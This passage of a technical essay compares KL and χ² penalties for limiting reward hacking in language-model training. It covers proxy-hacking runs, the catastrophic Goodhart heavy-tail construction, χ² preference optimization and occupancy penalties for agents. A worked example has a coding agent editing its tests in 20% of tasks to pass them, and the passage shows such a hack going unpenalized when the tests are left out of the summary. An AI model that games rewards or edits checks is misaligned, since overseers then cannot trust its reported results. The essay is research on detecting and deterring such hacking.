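| 0.025 | 16.59 ± 0.11 | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 ± 0.07 | 16.52 ± 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 ± 0.10 | 16.33 ± 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 ± 0.10 | 16.25 ± 0.13 |

At their best penalty strengths, χ² scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81, but with five seeds each, this difference is weak evidence for χ². The wider range of strengths at which χ² beat the base policy is better evidence. It did so at five strengths from 0.0008 to 0.08, a factor of 100, while KL did so at only two, about a factor of three apart.

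The researchers also had GPT-4o mini, another language model, choose between the trained chatbot's answers and the base policy's. At the best χ² strength, the trained chatbot won 52.8% of comparisons in the median run, and the five runs ranged from 52.0% to 54.0%. With KL, the median was 51.5%, but the five runs ranged from 11.9% to 53.8%, and one of them had hacked the proxy.

That run is hard to find in the reward scores. With a median of 16.81 and a standard deviation of 0.27, one run could have scored about 16.1 or 16.2, only slightly below the base policy. The 8-billion-parameter model therefore gave a nearly normal score to answers that lost 88% of their comparisons. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that a chatbot trained on this larger model could hack it given enough optimization, so they left out the comparison with training on the true reward. Small differences in these scores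 may be weak evidence of which answers people would prefer.

### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this for heavy-tailed rewards, whose probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. For any heavy-tailed proxy, any target $M$ and any small $\varepsilon$, some policy earns an average proxy reward above $M$ with a KL divergence below $\varepsilon$.

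To construct such a policy, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of answers that score above it to $c/t$. Those answers score more than $t$ each, so they add at least about $c$ to the average. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(\text{reward} > t)}.$$

A heavy tail makes the logarithm grow more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence approaches zero as $t$ rises.

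For example, suppose the proxy exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ under the base policy, for $x$ above 1, and let $c = 10$.

| Threshold t | Base policy's chance of exceeding t | Trained policy's chance | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence | √χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 316 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.0024 | 3,162 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in a million | 15 | 0.00003 | 31,623 |

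The gain stays the same while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. If the chance of exceeding $x$ were $e^{-x}$ instead, the same construction would gain about 10 with a KL divergence of about 10 at every threshold.

If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence has almost the same true return as the base policy. The trained chatbot can therefore have an enormous proxy return without being any more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They point out that measuring KL on state occupancy does not help, because the weakness is in KL itself.

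The χ² penalty grows in the table because the proxy there has a finite standard deviation, which limits the gain to that standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. With a heavier tail, such as $x^{-1.5}$, the variance is infinite and the χ² divergence in this construction also shrinks to zero. The proxy then has no correlation coefficient with the true reward, so Theorem 5.1 does not apply.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models are heavy-tailed, using two models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, for the larger model, 16,000 chatbot-written texts. The scores looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would rate very highly. A chatbot that produced the highest-scoring sequence from this search 1% of the time would have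 a KL divergence of 13.35 from its base policy and gain only about 0.026 in average reward. The search covered a tiny share of possible texts, so it cannot rule out rare, extreme scores.

Light-tailed error does not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward becomes arbitrarily large as the KL penalty weakens, if true reward has no upper limit and the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of true reward. In practice the error is probably not independent. Suppose the proxy is accurate for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones. Most answers with extremely high scores could then be mediocre ones with large errors. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such dependence explains why chatbots hack reward models whose scores look light-tailed.

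Designers can avoid the heavy-tail problem by limiting the reward, for example by giving a correct mathematical answer a score of 1 and a wrong one a score of 0. But a limit can introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would learn to ignore very large gains and losses if its designers capped the reward.

### χ² preference optimization

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) also proposes replacing KL with χ², but starts from a different kind of training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, without a separate reward model. For each answer, let $z$ be its probability under the trained chatbot divided by its probability under the base policy. DPO treats $\beta \log z$ as the answer's reward, up to a constant for each prompt, where $\beta$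 is the penalty strength. It adjusts the chatbot until these implied rewards fit the recorded preferences.

Their method, χ² preference optimization (χPO), changes one line of the program and uses $\beta(z + \log z)$ instead. The extra $z$ comes from adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. Suppose the data imply that one answer is better than another by $5\beta$, and the trained chatbot gives the worse answer as often as the base policy does. DPO would make the better answer $e^5$, or 148, times as likely as before. With χPO, the ratio must satisfy $z + \log z = 6$, so the answer becomes only 4.5 times as likely. If the data were wrong about that answer, the chatbot would have moved much less towards it.

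The theory concerns errors that come from having too few comparisons. The number needed depends on a coverage coefficient, which is the average of $z$ under the policy that the trained chatbot should match. By the definition of χ², this equals one plus that policy's χ² divergence from the base policy. If the policy always gave the same answer, and the base policy gave that answer 1% of the time, the coefficient would be 100.

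Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs to compete with a policy depends on that policy's own coefficient. For methods without this protection, the number typically depends on the largest coefficient of any policy the chatbot could learn. One badly covered kind of answer can then make these methods go wrong, even if good answers are well covered. The proof assumes that each answer has a bounded true reward and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference in their rewards. Huang and colleagues also show that no method can have the same guarantee for arbitrary preferences.

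More comparisons would reduce the errors that Huang and colleagues study, but no amount of data would correct a proxy that measures the wrong thing, such as average speed. The argument for χ² in ORPO covers both problems.

### An agent's transcript as the state

Language models increasingly work as agents that take many steps, such as searching the web, running programs and editing files. Laidlaw and colleagues expected action and occupancy penalties to diverge once designers trained models on tool use or multi-turn conversations. Tools can return unpredictable results, but Lemma A.7 assumes an environment without randomness.

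For KL, however, randomness alone does not separate the penalties. Let the state $h_t$ be the whole transcript so far, including every action and every tool output. The agent takes action $a_t$, and the tools then return an output $o_{t+1}$ with probability $P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$. The probability of reaching $h_t$ and taking $a_t$ is

$$P(h_0)\;\prod_{i=0}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid h_i)\;\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} P(o_{i+1} \mid h_i, a_i).$$

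The base policy's probability has the same first and last factors, because the tools respond to a given transcript and action the same way whichever policy chose the action. These factors cancel in the density ratio, leaving only the action probabilities. The rest of the argument is the same as for tokens, so the occupancy KL again equals $A/(1-\gamma)$. The argument works because each transcript contains its full history, so only one history can lead to it.

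In the earlier robot vacuum cleaner example, the state was only the robot's position, on the landing or at the bottom of the stairs, and the occupancy KL was 0.56. If the state included the robot's full history, a robot that fell at step 3 would be in a different state from one that fell at step 90, and the occupancy KL would rise to $A/(1-\gamma) = 0.71$.

With χ², the two penalties differ even on whole transcripts, because the ratios multiply over the steps. A designer can still calculate the transcript's density ratio exactly from the two models' action probabilities. But as with long answers, many small changes, even harmless ones, can make the divergence very large.

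### A summary as the state

When the penalty is a KL divergence, penalizing occupancy can differ from penalizing actions only if the state leaves out part of the agent's history. For example, the designer might compare only the files an agent has changed, the accounts it has altered or the messages it has sent, and ignore the steps that led to them.

Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1 when its program passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. The base policy edits the tests in 0.1% of tasks. One trained policy explains its steps in a new style but leaves the same files behind. Its action KL is 0.1 at each of 100 steps, for a total of 10. A second trained policy keeps the old style but edits the tests in 20% of tasks. The table compares both trained policies with the base policy at the end of a task, without discounting, on the assumption that editing the tests does not affect the other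 files.

| | KL on whole transcripts | KL on all files | KL on files other than tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New style, same files | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Edits the tests in 20% of tasks | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |

A penalty on whole transcripts penalizes the harmless policy 11 times as much as the hack. If editing the tests raises the proxy return by 0.2, a penalty strength of 0.23 cancels the gain. At that strength, the transcript penalty subtracts 2.3 from the harmless policy's return for its new style, more than any improvement could offset when the reward is at most 1. A penalty on all files subtracts nothing for the new style.

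Treating transcripts that leave the same files as one outcome cannot increase the KL divergence. At equal strength, the penalty on files is therefore never larger than the penalty on transcripts, and it cannot deter a hack that the transcript penalty would allow. But the designer can make the file penalty stronger without suppressing harmless changes, which matches the simulator results.

The last column shows that, as with missing sensors, the hack incurs no penalty if the designer leaves the tests out of the summary. A summary also makes the penalty harder to compute. Many transcripts can lead to the same files, so a program cannot compute the density ratio directly from the models' probabilities. It would have to estimate the ratio, perhaps with a discriminator as in ORPO.

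### Which training recipes keep the KL penalty

Many developers have instead removed the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the teams behind the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty in 2025 for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer. The penalty slows training and may not improve the result. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping it is riskier when the reward comes from a reward model or from another language model acting as judge.

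Ackermann and colleagues propose penalizing the size of the training gradient, which steers the model towards behavior whose proxy reward does not change sharply under small adjustments. They argue that hacks are often narrow peaks in the proxy, such as a particular format that leads a judge to accept wrong answers. In their experiments, the method did better than a KL penalty, whether the reward came from reward models, rules or judges. But it has no base policy to fall back on, and they acknowledge that their theory does not rule out hacks on broad, flat parts of the proxy.

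Yang and colleagues kept the KL penalty in GUI-Libra, the method described earlier for training agents to use phone apps and websites. Their main theorem relates an agent's accuracy on recorded steps to its success on whole tasks:

$$\text{success rate} \;\ge\; 1 - H\,C\,(1 - M - \eta).$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in a task, $M$ is the probability of matching the demonstrator's action on recorded screens, and $\eta$ is the probability of choosing a different action that would also work. $C$ is the largest density ratio between the states the agent visits and those in the recorded data. With 20 steps, no mismatch between these two sets of states ($C = 1$) and a wrong action 1% of the time, the theorem guarantees a success rate of at least 80%. If some screen is five times as frequent in the agent's visits as in the recorded data, the guarantee falls to zero.

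The KL penalty limits $C$ through the bound described earlier, which was already loose when the rarest state made up 0.1% of the data. Yang and colleagues' theory treats an agent's history as part of its state, so almost every state is unique. If each of the 40,000 steps in their reinforcement learning data were a separate state, the bound would allow $C to rise by about 113,000 for a 20-step task with a KL limit of 0.01. The theorem would not apply to an agent that reached a history missing from the data.

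Yang and colleagues trained agents with and without the penalty from the same starting points. Training rewards rose almost identically, but without the penalty, performance on both recorded steps and whole tasks got worse during training. Across saved versions of the agents, the correlation between recorded-step scores and whole-task scores was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. This is indirect evidence about state mismatch, because it compares scores, not the screens the agents visited.

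For the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, they also tried several penalty strengths and measured success on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks. The model completed 13.0% of the tasks before reinforcement learning.

| KL penalty strength | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.2% |
| 0.01 | 21.7% |
| 0.05 | 20.0% |

The percentages fit a total of 115 tasks, so training with the best penalty strength led to 29 completed tasks, compared with 25 without a penalty. That difference is small, and the two stronger penalties gave no advantage over no penalty.

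The penalty in GUI-Libra compares action probabilities on recorded screens, so it does not directly penalize an agent for reaching screens outside the data or for what it does there. Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment covered only single answers, where occupancy and action penalties are the same. Neither experiment therefore tests whether an occupancy penalty works better for language-model agents. A phone agent would suit such a test because, after each task, a program can record which settings, files and messages have changed and compare those changes with the base policy's.
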